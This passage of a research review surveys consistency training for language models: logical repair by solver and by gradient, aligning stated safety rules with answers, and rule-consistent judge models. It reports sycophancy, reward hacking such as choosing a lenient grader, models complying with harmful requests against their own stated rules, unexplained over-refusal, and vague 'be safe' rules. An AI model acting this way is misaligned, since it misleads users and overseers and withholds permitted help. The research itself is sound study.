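But the divergence compares two models, so it doesn't measure how often repeated samples from one model agree. One model could use the same trick every time while a larger model used another. The tasks also differ. The sycophancy prompts all concern greatest common divisors, so similar responses are expected, while the reward-hacking tests range from programming to choosing a lenient grader. A better predictor would be how often the model gives each response before training, measured on the same prompts later used to test for flips.

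Reward hacking rose, however, in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may hack more coherently, which would make the behaviour more stable. Stability could then explain both results, but they had only one seed per model and didn't measure stability separately at each size.

### Why hint-based training had the opposite effect on sycophancy

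BCT and ACT increased sycophancy in most of these runs, whereas both methods reduced it in the studies by Chua, Irpan and their colleagues. The disagreement is clearest for ACT, which reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20, a result that could easily be due to chance.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose answers to plain prompts were usually not sycophantic, so copying those answers spread good behaviour. The models trained to be sycophantic confirmed an average of 78% of users' wrong answers before consistency training. Africa and Mani say these models' answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic too, in which case one-sided training would have preserved the sycophancy.

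The label-generating methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The earlier hint-based studies mostly used instruction-tuned models.

But the explanation doesn't fit the example prompts well. The plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and only the hinted version includes a user's answer to agree with. A response to the plain prompt can only be wrong or oddly worded. Checking the accuracy of the plain answers before training would show whether they were poor targets.

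The methods also differed in when they computed their targets. Chua and colleagues stored responses from the original model, so their targets couldn't change. Africa and Mani's appendix describes a version of BCT that recalculates the target probabilities from the plain prompt at every step. If those probabilities come from the model being trained, its answers to the plain prompt can drift, though they are meant to stay fixed.

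ACT is also poorly suited to these prompts because it compares internal activity only over the text that both prompts end with. The plain example ends with the numbers 56 and 21, and the hinted one ends with "Is this right?", so there is almost no shared text to match.

Finally, the low MMLU scores could explain part of the rise in sycophancy as well as the fall in reward hacking. A model has to calculate the greatest common divisor to correct a user's mistake. If training damaged that ability, the model might agree with more wrong answers even if its tendency to flatter the user hadn't changed.

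## Statements linked by logic: explicit minimal repair and repair by gradient

Some contradictions involve several statements. For example, a model may accept "an albatross is a bird" and "every bird is an animal" but deny "an albatross is an animal". Researchers have tried two ways of choosing which of the three judgments to change. A solver can compare the possible repairs and pick the smallest, without changing the model's parameters. Or fine-tuning can penalize the contradiction, and the gradient then determines what changes.

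### Finding the cheapest repair with a solver

A weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) solver takes weighted logical conditions and assigns true or false to every statement so as to minimize the total weight of the conditions it breaks. To repair a model's answers, researchers enter each answer as a condition weighted by the model's confidence, and add the rules that connect the statements.

Suppose the model's credences in the three albatross statements are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. Of the eight ways to assign true and false to them, only the model's current assignment is logically inconsistent. The table shows the penalty for flipping each answer alone, using either the log-odds or the plain confidence in that answer as the weight.

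| Repair | Cost in log-odds | Cost in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deny "an albatross is a bird" | 2.94 | 0.95 |
| Deny "every bird is an animal" | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Accept "an albatross is an animal" | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Accepting the conclusion is the smallest repair by both confidence and log-odds. The two measures can rank repairs differently when one repair requires several flips. Flipping two answers held at 0.6 is a larger change by confidence than flipping one held at 0.99, but by log-odds it would take twelve answers at 0.6 to outweigh the one at 0.99.

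Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, used confidence as the weight. They asked Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, about 12,525 simple facts concerning 85 animals and plants. They also supplied 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", so in their system "every bird is an animal" would be a given rule instead of one of the model's judgments. The rules had finite weights too, so the solver leaves a contradiction in place when the penalty for breaking a rule is smaller than the penalty for any flip that would resolve it.

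The solver raised consistency to about 95%, compared with about 74% in a check that only reminded the model of its answers on unrelated subjects. Consistency is how often the system accepts a rule's conclusion when it accepts the rule's condition. Accuracy also improved, with the F1 score rising from 69.3 to 85.8. F1 combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of true statements that get a yes.

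Most of these repairs must have changed a yes to a no. Before the repair, Macaw answered yes to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its yes answers were right. For example, it answered yes to the statement that a poodle is a bathroom. To reach an F1 score of 85.8, the system must give at least a quarter fewer yes answers than before, however many true statements it accepts.

One example shows why it helps to consider many statements together. Macaw classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have broken several other rules, including one linking it to the model's answer that a pine is a tree. The solver therefore kept "plant" and dropped "vertebrate".

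The same mechanism can overturn a correct answer. Macaw answered correctly that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several rules weakly linked those properties to cats, and together they outweighed its answer about the cat. The system included weak backward rules like these ("anything with a tail is a dog, a cat or…") because an implication holds whenever its condition is false. Without them, it could satisfy every "if A then B" rule by labelling every statement false.

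Mitchell and colleagues' system, ConCoRD, does not need hand-written rules. A second language model estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another, and the solver weighs these estimates against the first model's odds for each answer. On the BeliefBank facts, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 score from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. Using the supplied rules instead of these estimates gave higher consistency (0.934) but a lower F1 score (0.862).

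ConCoRD also had to correct a bias against statements with many consequences. Suppose the model accepts "an albatross is a bird" with a credence of 0.95, and this implies 20 other statements, of which the model accepts 17 and denies three, with a credence of 0.05 in each. If the second model gives every implication a probability of 90%, each broken one adds a penalty of −log(0.1), or 2.30. If the two models have equal weight, the total penalty is 6.9 for leaving the contradictions alone and 8.8 for accepting the three denied statements. Denying that an albatross is a bird adds a penalty of only 2.94, so the solver would choose to deny it, even though 17 of the 20 consequences support the original answer.

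To prevent this, Mitchell and colleagues apply only half the penalty to an implication whose condition is false. Denying "bird" then adds 20 × 1.15, or 23, to the total penalty, so the method keeps the judgment. The correction improved results throughout their tests. It is a little like entrenchment, because it protects a statement that many accepted judgments depend on.

### How a gradient repairs an implication

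In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) fine-tuned with the semantic loss, a 2018 method that penalizes a model for giving probability to combinations of answers that break a logical rule.

Let A be "an albatross is a bird" and B "an albatross is an animal", and take "if A then B" as given. Only accepting A while denying B breaks the rule. If the model's credences are p_A and p_B and we treat the answers as independent, the rule holds with probability

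P = 1 − p_A(1 − p_B),

and the loss is −log P. Its derivatives with respect to the credences are (1 − p_B)/P for A and −p_A/P for B. To get the pushes on the log-odds, we reverse the signs and multiply by p_A(1 − p_A) and p_B(1 − p_B):

push on A = −(1 − p_A) · k and push on B = +p_B · k, where k = p_A(1 − p_B)/P.

The ratio of the push to drop A to the push to accept B is therefore (1 − p_A) to p_B. A falls more easily when the model is less sure of it, and B rises more easily when the model denies it less firmly.

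| Starting credences in A and B | Push on A | Push on B | What flips first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | −0.26 | +0.51 | B, to yes |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | −0.51 | +0.17 | A, to no |

The starting gradients alone don't prove that the faster-moving judgment flips first, since it may have further to go. But if the two judgments have separate parameters, we can follow the whole path. Let a be the log-odds of A and d the log-odds against B. Then G(a) − G(d) stays constant during training, where G(x) = x + eˣ. Because G increases with x, whichever of a and d starts closer to zero reaches zero first. So B flips if p_A + p_B is greater than 1, and A flips if the sum is less than 1. The Lisbon pair followed this rule.

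A solver with log-odds weights would make the same choices. In the first case, the penalty would be 2.20 for dropping A and 1.39 for accepting B. In the second, it would be 0.85 for dropping A and 2.20 for accepting B.

But the gradient also changes the other judgment. In the first case, the credence in A has fallen from 0.90 to 0.84 by the time B flips, and it keeps falling afterwards because lowering it still reduces the loss slightly. If training lasted about 70 times as long as B took to flip, A would flip too, and the model would deny that an albatross is a bird. Its answers would still satisfy the rule, but it would have lost a correct judgment unnecessarily.

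This drift comes partly from treating the answers as independent. Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.7 in B are coherent, because an animal need not be a bird. But the formula gives the rule a probability of only 0.82, so training keeps changing both credences.

Other differentiable versions of "if A then B" revise different sides. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) examines several that treat a credence as a degree of truth. The Kleene–Dienes version scores the rule as the larger of 1 − p_A and p_B, so only the larger term has a gradient. It would raise only B in the first albatross case and lower only A in the second. The paper calls this choice "somewhat arbitrary", and near p_A + p_B = 1 a tiny difference in credence would determine which one changes. The Gödel version never lowers A, so B has to rise even if the model barely believed A.

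Always protecting A would be a poor policy, because many rules apply to things for which both statements are false. If a model has partial credence that an albatross is a fish, the repair shouldn't raise its credence that an albatross has gills. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) shows that the Reichenbach version, which has the same formula as P, mostly lowers A when both credences are close to 0.

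### Where the gradient and the solver diverge

The two methods also agree when training can change all three albatross judgments, including "every bird is an animal". The semantic loss pushes each judgment in proportion to 1 minus the model's confidence in its current answer. With the credences used for the solver, these values are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. The denied conclusion has the largest value, so it moves fastest and flips first, which is also the solver's minimal repair. Gradient descent on this loss always makes the same first flip as a log-odds solver when a single rule forbids only one combination of answers and the judgments have separate parameters that respond equally.

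Several overlapping rules can break the agreement. Suppose the model assigns a credence of 0.9 to "an albatross is a bird" but only 0.3 to each of three consequences: that an albatross has feathers, lays eggs and has a beak. The log-odds penalty is 2.20 for denying that an albatross is a bird and 3 × 0.85, or 2.54, for accepting all three consequences, so a solver would deny that it is a bird.

Gradient descent on the three separate losses does the opposite. Every rule pushes on "bird", but each push is small because the credence in "bird" is high. That credence has fallen only to 0.77 by the time the consequences flip to yes. Gradient descent would need five denied consequences to flip "bird" first, whereas the solver needs three. With three or four, training makes a larger repair than necessary by the log-odds measure, though in this example it happens to give the right answers.

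Which statements survive depends on how the designer writes the loss, even when the logical meaning is the same. The designer could combine the three rules into a single condition, "if an albatross is a bird, it has all three properties". Its probability is 1 − p_A + p_A · p_B³, where p_B is the credence in each consequence. The initial push on "bird" is then about five times as strong as the push on each consequence, and "bird" flips to no.

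Shared parameters create further differences between repair by gradient and a solver's minimal repair. In the case with credences of 0.7 and 0.1, a gradient cosine of 0.6 between A and B changes the push on B from +0.17 to −0.14, so the model initially becomes surer that an albatross is not an animal, although the loss favours accepting that it is. As in the Lisbon calculation, overlap alone doesn't change which judgment flips first, but gradients of different lengths can. A solver's weights don't represent gradient overlap or length.

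Training on other statements can matter even more. A solver can flip the answer for "albatross" without affecting "pelican", but a parameter update may change both. If most training examples push towards the same answer, whether yes or no, the model may learn to give that answer to everything.

### Experiments with the semantic loss

Calanzone and colleagues saw this kind of collapse in both directions. They trained on 1,072 BeliefBank facts about seven subjects, such as the albatross, and tested on the facts about 85 others.

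They didn't rely on the bare implication, because a model can satisfy it by rejecting A as well as by accepting both A and B. Where the training data listed A as true, they added that fact to the condition, so that only accepting both statements satisfies it. The loss becomes −log p_A − log p_B, and the pushes become 1 − p_A and 1 − p_B. With credences of 0.7 and 0.1, the pushes are +0.3 and +0.9, so both judgments move towards yes. The bare implication would instead drop A. Like one-sided training, the added fact determines in advance that A will be kept.

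The first experiment fine-tuned the same 770-million-parameter Macaw model, raising its F1 score from 0.81 to 0.96 and its consistency on implications from 0.83 to 0.99. ConCoRD reached 0.91 on both. These scores don't isolate the effect of using a gradient instead of a solver, because the model trained with the semantic loss was given correct facts and rules, whereas ConCoRD had to estimate the rules and had no facts fixed as true.

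Training with ordinary cross-entropy on the listed conditions, without the rules, reduced F1 to 0.03. About 90% of the facts were false, and the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything. The semantic loss lost its advantage as the training data grew. When both methods could use 75% of all the facts, including conclusions, cross-entropy scored 0.97 and the semantic loss 0.95, with equal consistency.

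*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025), the fuller version of this work, tested LLaMA-2-7B with several kinds of rule. The table shows the model's F1 score on facts and how often its answers were consistent with each other. For negation, answers are consistent if the model gives opposite answers to "an albatross is an organism" and "an albatross is not an organism".

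| Training | F1 on facts | Implications satisfied | Negations satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Cross-entropy on facts | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Negation rules only | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Implications with known facts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both kinds of rule together | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Training on implications made the model almost perfect on facts and implications, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. It may have ignored the word "not", which this training never required it to handle.

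The collapse is plainer on a second dataset, EntailmentBank. When the prompt asked for yes or no, the model trained on implications answered yes to 2,557 of 2,635 statements, never answered no, and gave no valid answer to the remaining 78. The model was 98% consistent on this dataset, but every statement in it is true, so a model that says yes to everything would score equally well.

Adding negation rules penalizes a model for always giving the same answer, because answering yes to both a statement and its negation now breaks a rule. Training on implications and negations together raised consistency on negations to 0.82, but it gave lower accuracy on facts than training on implications alone. On EntailmentBank, the resulting model wrongly answered no to 486 statements. It also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 52 to 62, whereas training with cross-entropy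 on the facts raised perplexity to 117.

These scores don't show which judgment changed in each contradiction. Implication consistency could rise because the model accepts B or because it denies A, since the measure excludes any rule whose condition the model denies. The high F1 score is evidence against wholesale denial in the model trained on implications, but comparing its repairs with the minimal ones would still require a flip table.

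### Training on the solver's answer

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. Their method first chooses a consistent set of judgments explicitly and then fine-tunes the model on it.

The model writes some initial claims, followed by statements that each claim implies or contradicts. It then estimates the probability that each statement is true. The program multiplies these probabilities to score each way of labeling the statements true or false, and keeps the highest-scoring labeling that is consistent.

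For the albatross with credences of 0.9 and 0.2, accepting both statements scores 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. Denying both scores 0.08, and accepting only "animal" scores 0.02, so the program labels both true. With credences of 0.7 and 0.1, denying both scores highest, at 0.27, and the program relabels the model's initial claim as false. Maximizing this product is equivalent to minimizing the log-odds given up, so the labels are a minimal repair among the statements considered.

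Fine-tuning then trains the model on these fixed labels, so, as with DCO, how fast each judgment responds matters only if training stops too early. However, the program repairs each group of a claim and its related statements separately, so labels from different groups can still conflict.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B with CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.5% without any correct labels from people. Without the consistency step, accuracy was 77.5%, so choosing a consistent set seems to account for about half the gain. However, the two trained results each have a considerable uncertainty of about 3 points. Training only on the initial claims also reached 80.0%.

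They also used 250 pairs of similar claims in which exactly one claim is true. In one pair, for example, the claims are that the actress Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland. The share of pairs in which the model accepted both claims fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. The other outcomes follow from the reported accuracy.

| Model's judgments on the pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
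| Both claims true | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Both claims false | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| Right on both | 36.8% | 49.6% |
| Wrong on both | 10.4% | 3.6% |

A rise in double denial therefore offset much of the fall in double acceptance. The share of pairs with matching answers, one of which must be wrong, fell only from 52.8% to 46.8%. The model improved more clearly on the other pairs, where it became much more likely to choose the right claim.

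Fine-tuning also performed better than using the chosen labels directly. Akyürek and colleagues built a set of related statements around each test claim and reported the label that the consistency step gave the claim, which was correct 77.7% of the time. The best fine-tuned model reached 85.5%. Training on thousands of labels at once may make up for mistakes in some of them, as it did with majority votes. But training only on related claims, without implications or contradictions, achieved 84.5%, so the logical step doesn't explain most of this difference.

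Incorrect rules can also produce incorrect labels. Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 implications and contradictions the model had written and found 74 valid. After the model reviewed its own list and discarded about two thirds, 27 of the remaining 33 were valid. An invalid implication can make the program reverse a correct judgment even when it successfully minimizes its objective.

When the initial claim comes from a trusted source, the program treats it as true and discards anything that conflicts with it. This allows a model to learn new information along with some of its consequences. After training on ten invented facts, the model correctly answered 30% of questions that required combining a new fact with others, compared with 0.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the facts alone. With 1,000 facts, the figures were 15.4% and 4.1%.

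### What newer models add

All these repairs involved models that are now old and small. Calanzone and colleagues (2025) extended the semantic loss to Llama 3.1 8B, where training on both kinds of rule raised the average of six accuracy and consistency scores from 0.52 to 0.78. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), still listed efficient methods for satisfying several kinds of consistency at once as a task for future research.

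It is unclear whether larger models need less repair. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested twelve pretrained models on sets of statements like the albatross example, such as "a golden retriever is a dog", "every dog is a mammal" and "a golden retriever is a mammal". They counted how often a model's credences gave the rule a higher probability of being satisfied than credences of 0.5 would. The share fell from 81% in the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 40% in the 12-billion-parameter version. It also fell with size in the Llama models and, less steadily, in the Qwen models.

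The larger models can fail this test without denying that golden retrievers are mammals. The test converts the probability of the next word into a credence, and after "a golden retriever is a", a model that knows more may put most of its probability on "dog" and little on "mammal". On simple implications, the largest Gemma model's credence was on average 0.24 higher for the premise than for the conclusion, whereas the smallest model's was 0.17 higher for the conclusion. The threshold is also strict. A model with credences of 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B accepts both, but satisfies "if A then B" with a probability of only 0.73, which counts as a failure because it is below the 0.75 that credences of 0.5 in both would give.

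If the semantic loss were applied to next-word credences, it would still treat the preference for "dog" as a partial contradiction and lower it, although the model had made no mistake. Richardson and colleagues also caution against replacing ordinary training with such losses. An implication rules out only one of four combinations of answers, while a training text that states both facts rules out three and can give a stronger signal. The researchers analysed the gradients mathematically but didn't train models at scale with these losses, so it is untested how often gradient descent would find the smallest repair in a large current model.

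## A general rule against a particular verdict

Researchers supplied most of the rules in the albatross experiments and treated them as fixed. But a model can also state its own rule and then give an answer that breaks it. Fine-tuning could then change either the rule or the answer.

Such conflicts are common. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compared the safety rules that four leading models stated for 45 categories of harm with the models' responses to harmful requests. The models often complied with requests that their stated rules required them always to refuse. Reasoning models were the most consistent, but they failed to state a rule for 29% of the categories, so they could not break one there.

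### Training the answer, the rule or both

As described earlier, the Self-CTRL method of Pres and colleagues has separate gradient terms for a model's answers and its stated rules, so it can repair such a conflict from either side. Let y be the model's answer to a request x, and let r be the rule it states in response to a question m about how it handles requests of that kind. The score φ(r, y) is high if the answer follows the rule. Training moves the parameters in the direction

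E[(λ ∇log p(y | x) + (1 − λ) ∇log p(r | m)) · φ(r, y)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Setting λ to 1 trains only the answers, 0 trains only the rules, and 0.5 trains both equally.

At each step, the model writes eight candidate answers and eight candidate rules. The program scores each answer only against the most probable rule, and each rule only against the most probable answer. If a model complies with a request slightly more often than it refuses, training may therefore adjust its rule as if it always complied.

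Pres and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 756 requests in categories such as privacy and dangerous activity. For each category, they asked the model what it would not write, what it would write and under what conditions. Eight copies of the model then judged whether each answer followed the rule, and φ was their average score. Four copies were instructed to favour a particular ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and four to reject one. In the one-sided runs, they penalised drift in the untrained side.

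In the table, attack success is the share of harmful requests in a standard test that the model fulfilled. To measure predictive gain, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the model's rule. If Gemini's accuracy was A with the rule and B without it, the gain is (A − B)/(1 − B). The next column shows how often the model refused new requests that, according to Gemini, its rule required it to refuse.

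| Training | Attack success | Predictive gain | Refused when the rule required it | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | −0.09 | 36% | 1–3% |
| Answers only | 0.5% | −0.29 | 62% | 10% |
| Both | 3.5% | 0.66 | 91% | 7% |
| Rules only | below 15% | 0.81 | 92% | 3% |

Before training, seeing the rules slightly lowered the accuracy of Gemini's guesses, from 73% to about 71% (a gain of −0.09). After rule training, seeing the rule raised accuracy from 73% to about 95%.

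The lower gain after answer training is misleading, because Gemini's accuracy with the rule was still about 72%, while its accuracy without the rule rose to 78.5%. Pres and colleagues suggest that the original rules were too vague to shift the answers in any particular direction, so training made the model more cautious in general. In a control run, the judge saw only the answer and had to decide whether the model would endorse it. The model from this run refused slightly more reliably when its rule required refusal than the model trained to follow its rules. Much of the improvement may therefore not depend on the stated rule.

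### Both sides can move too far

In the mixed run, the fall in attack success shows that the answers changed. The rules must have changed too, because training the answers alone lowered the predictive gain, while mixed training raised it to 0.66.

In one example, a user asks the model to read university applicants' personal statements and point out minority candidates who might struggle with the programme's "traditional values". The original model has a rule against promoting discrimination but offers to help. After answer training, it keeps a strict rule and refuses. After rule training, it still asks for the statements, but its rule now forbids only extreme content such as instructions for suicide or recipes for explosives.

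After mixed training, the model refuses even though its rule forbids only graphic violence and similar material. The rule has become looser while the answer has become stricter, so the rule no longer explains the refusal. The same happens in three of the four examples that Pres and colleagues print from this run. The judges still gave all three a perfect score, presumably because a refusal can't break a rule about what the model will not write.

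To discourage such refusals, Pres and colleagues add as much as 0.4 points when training the answers if the model either attempts the request or has a rule that justifies refusing. The table shows an answer's total score if all the judges are certain.

| | Model complies | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule forbids the request | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Rule allows the request | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The two genuine repairs earn 1.4 points each, so the reward doesn't favour either side. An unexplained refusal earns 1.0, which is worse than complying under the same rule but much better than the original contradiction. One rule also covers a category of requests, so training could loosen it because of one request after the model has already learned to refuse another.

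### A rule that fits every answer

A contradiction can also disappear because the model's rule becomes vague. Pres and colleagues found that models often ended up stating the principle "be safe" for every kind of request. Almost any answer fits this principle under some reading of "safe". The answer stays the same and the rule still sounds strict, so a flip table would show the contradiction resolved with neither side flipped.

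The extra reward for engaging with requests blocks a different shortcut, in which a model claims to refuse everything and then does so, but it doesn't prevent this one. Continued training on ordinary instructions also works against blanket refusal. To discourage vague rules, Pres and colleagues asked for concrete criteria and merged overlapping principles into ten distinct categories. The varied judges were another safeguard. A single lenient judge might give "be safe" a score of 1, but if half of the eight judges read it strictly and decide the answer breaks it, the score falls to 0.5. A precise rule that all eight interpret the same way would earn more.

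A better safeguard would be to ask how probable the rule makes the answer, because a vague rule doesn't make any particular answer very probable. Pres and colleagues tried this, but their judges' probabilities varied too little to guide training. They switched to asking only whether an answer follows the rule, and they consider this switch their biggest limitation.

The stricter score did work in a simpler experiment with coins. The model had learned to simulate flips of 100 named coins with different biases, and its "rule" for each coin was the probability of heads it stated. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, stating 0.8 gives an average log-likelihood of −0.50 per flip, while stating 0.5 gives −0.69. Pres and colleagues trained only the stated probabilities for 40 coins whose biases the model had never been told. The R² between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips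 rose from −0.23 to 0.65, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than stating the average bias for every coin.

The safeguards against vague rules also depend on which requests are used in training. Qwen3-8B complied with most of them before training, so a vague rule and a precise one could earn similar scores. Rule training made the model's rules only slightly more useful for predicting its answers. Pres and colleagues recommend including requests on both sides of a rule's intended boundary.

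### Violations that disappear in a long ruleset

Judge models show a similar conflict between a general statement and a particular case. The claim that a response breaks none of the rules is general, so a single violation refutes it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often make this claim about a response even though they find a violation when they check it against one of the rules alone.

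In one example, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The response says melatonin is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this response broke a rule against giving regulated advice, such as medical advice. When the model read the same rule in a list of 57 rules, it found no violation.

The 57 rules were a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Liao and colleagues tested six judges on 500 responses, asking whether a response broke the rules and allowing the answers "yes", "no" and "unsure". The verdict on the ruleset should be "yes" if any single-rule verdict is "yes", and "unsure" if none is "yes" but at least one is "unsure". The judges violated this requirement for roughly 10–30% of responses with two rules and 40–80% with all 57.

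Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates when read alone and in the full list, and almost all the shifts were towards leniency. The judges could combine their verdicts correctly, since when they had to give a verdict on every rule before judging the whole set, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones. The conflict arose because they interpreted individual rules differently when they read them in the full list.

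The lenient verdicts may still have been right. Some of the largest shifts involved rules such as "Be creative" and "Be warm", which a judge reading them alone could apply to responses that don't need to be creative or warm. Small errors also add up, so a judge that wrongly finds a violation of each rule 2% of the time, independently, will wrongly find at least one among 57 rules for 68% of responses. Liao and colleagues took the median of five verdicts to check whether random variation explained the inconsistency, and the rate of inconsistency hardly changed. But this check wouldn't catch a mistake that the judge makes every time.

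### Stricter on rulesets or more lenient on rules

Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B to make its ruleset verdicts agree with its single-rule verdicts. Before training, the original model judged each rule twice in separate prompts, and these verdicts supplied a fixed target. If Pᵢ is the share of verdicts on rule i that were not "yes", a ruleset verdict of "yes" earns

1 − P₁ × P₂ × … × P₅₇.

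If the model found a violation of one rule in one of its two attempts and no other violations, "yes" earns 0.5. With three such rules, it earns 0.875, so doubts about several rules together strongly favour "yes". A separate penalty kept the single-rule verdicts close to the original ones, and a smaller reward encouraged the overall verdict to match the list of verdicts the model gave with it.

On new responses, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the ruleset verdicts but only 3.7% of the single-rule verdicts. The 3.7% understates the change on single rules, because each response has 57 single-rule verdicts and about two of them changed. It is fairer to compare one combined single-rule verdict per response, and 7.2% of those changed. Ruleset verdicts still changed about five times as often. Since the original ruleset verdicts were almost always the more lenient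 ones, training must have mainly made the judge stricter on rulesets rather than more lenient on single rules.

The trained model also reasoned about individual rules in more depth, and its average reasoning length rose from 1,600 to 2,200 tokens. Some of its leniency before training may therefore have come from considering the listed rules too briefly.

Qwen3-8B became strict in a much less useful way. Training changed 81.6% of its ruleset verdicts, and afterwards it almost always answered "yes". This made it much more consistent, because at least one of the 57 separate verdicts is usually "yes" too. But it now found a violation in nearly every response, so it couldn't tell good responses from bad ones.

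Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained judges in the same direction in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*. A slowly updated copy of the judge reads one criterion at a time and guides the judge that reads the whole list. After training on questions about research, Qwen3-14B agreed with the original model on 92.5% of verdicts when judging one criterion at a time and 80.6% when judging the full list. The single-criterion verdicts, which supplied the training target, again changed less, though they did change.

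### Rewriting the rules

Liao and colleagues also removed contradictions by revising the rules without changing the judge. In their method, one program rewrites the rules to make them less ambiguous, and another searches for cases that are still unclear. The two best rulesets made 17.8% and 21.4% of the responses newly consistent, while 4.0% became inconsistent.

The revised rules state their exceptions, which is the opposite of retreating to "be safe". For example, one version replaces "Be warm" with a request for a friendly and empathetic tone "unless the user's prompt or a requested persona indicates otherwise". A response that is formal for good reason no longer breaks the rule, whether the judge reads the rule alone or in the list.

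However, clearer rules aren't necessarily better. One revised ruleset puts the user's explicit instructions above the safety and legal rules whenever they conflict. OpenAI's original document ranks its rules, and users can't override those at the top. The rewriting program had only a version without the ranks, so it produced its own order. Liao and colleagues consider both revisions valid readings of the unranked rules, but they say people should check the results and the ruleset's designers should choose the order.

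### What could justify either side

Pres and colleagues choose which side to train according to what the training is for. Their position paper distinguishes self-description, which changes what a model reports about itself, from self-alignment, which changes its behaviour to match the report. Training a model's answers serves safety and training its rules serves predictability, but neither purpose is evidence that a particular rule or answer is right.

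The question put to the model could give a reason to revise one side rather than the other. If the model is asked how it behaves, a rule that misdescribes its answers is false and should change. If it is asked for a commitment that users can rely on, the answers should change. The Self-CTRL prompts leave this unclear because they ask the model to "describe how you handle" requests but also call the result its "own safety policy". The coin experiment is clearer because the stated probability is only a description. The true biases were also known, and the stated ones moved closer to them, with R² rising from −0.40 to 0.60.

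Counting the changes needed to remove a contradiction doesn't settle which side should be revised. If a model complies with 64 of 100 requests that its rule forbids, it can become consistent by changing either one rule or 64 answers. But the rule might protect people from harm, and discarding it would also remove the reason for the 36 refusals. For the judges, counting changes favours revising the ruleset verdict, because the alternative is to reverse every single-rule verdict that found a violation. Neither paper uses this argument.

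Liao and colleagues come closer to giving a reason for favouring one side. They argue that surrounding rules shouldn't silently weaken a rule that its designers meant to be absolute. The judges were more lenient even on some of OpenAI's highest-ranking rules, such as the one about trying to prevent imminent harm. Liao and colleagues also point out that developers usually train models with verdicts on single rules. Yet they call training in the other direction "equally valid" and ask only that designers make the choice explicit.

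Evidence about accuracy would be a stronger reason. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were more accurate when they considered one criterion at a time than a whole checklist. But it tested judgments of instruction following, where one requirement seldom creates an exception to another. Yu and colleagues add that reordering a list of criteria can change a verdict, which is a good reason to distrust judgments of the whole list and can't happen when there is only one criterion.

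But a rule read alone doesn't always have one correct interpretation. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* tested an adapted version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and for 20 of 56 rules, judge models disagreed in over half of the cases. Liao and colleagues also cite the legal principle that a text should be read as a whole. In law, however, the text itself or an established order of authority usually determines which of two conflicting provisions applies.

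The best choice may therefore depend on the rule. For a rule against encouraging self-harm, missing a violation is usually worse than raising a false alarm, which favours the stricter single-rule verdict. For "Be creative", the rest of the ruleset may give a good reason to excuse the response. The training reward treats both rules alike, since violating either is enough to make "yes" the target.
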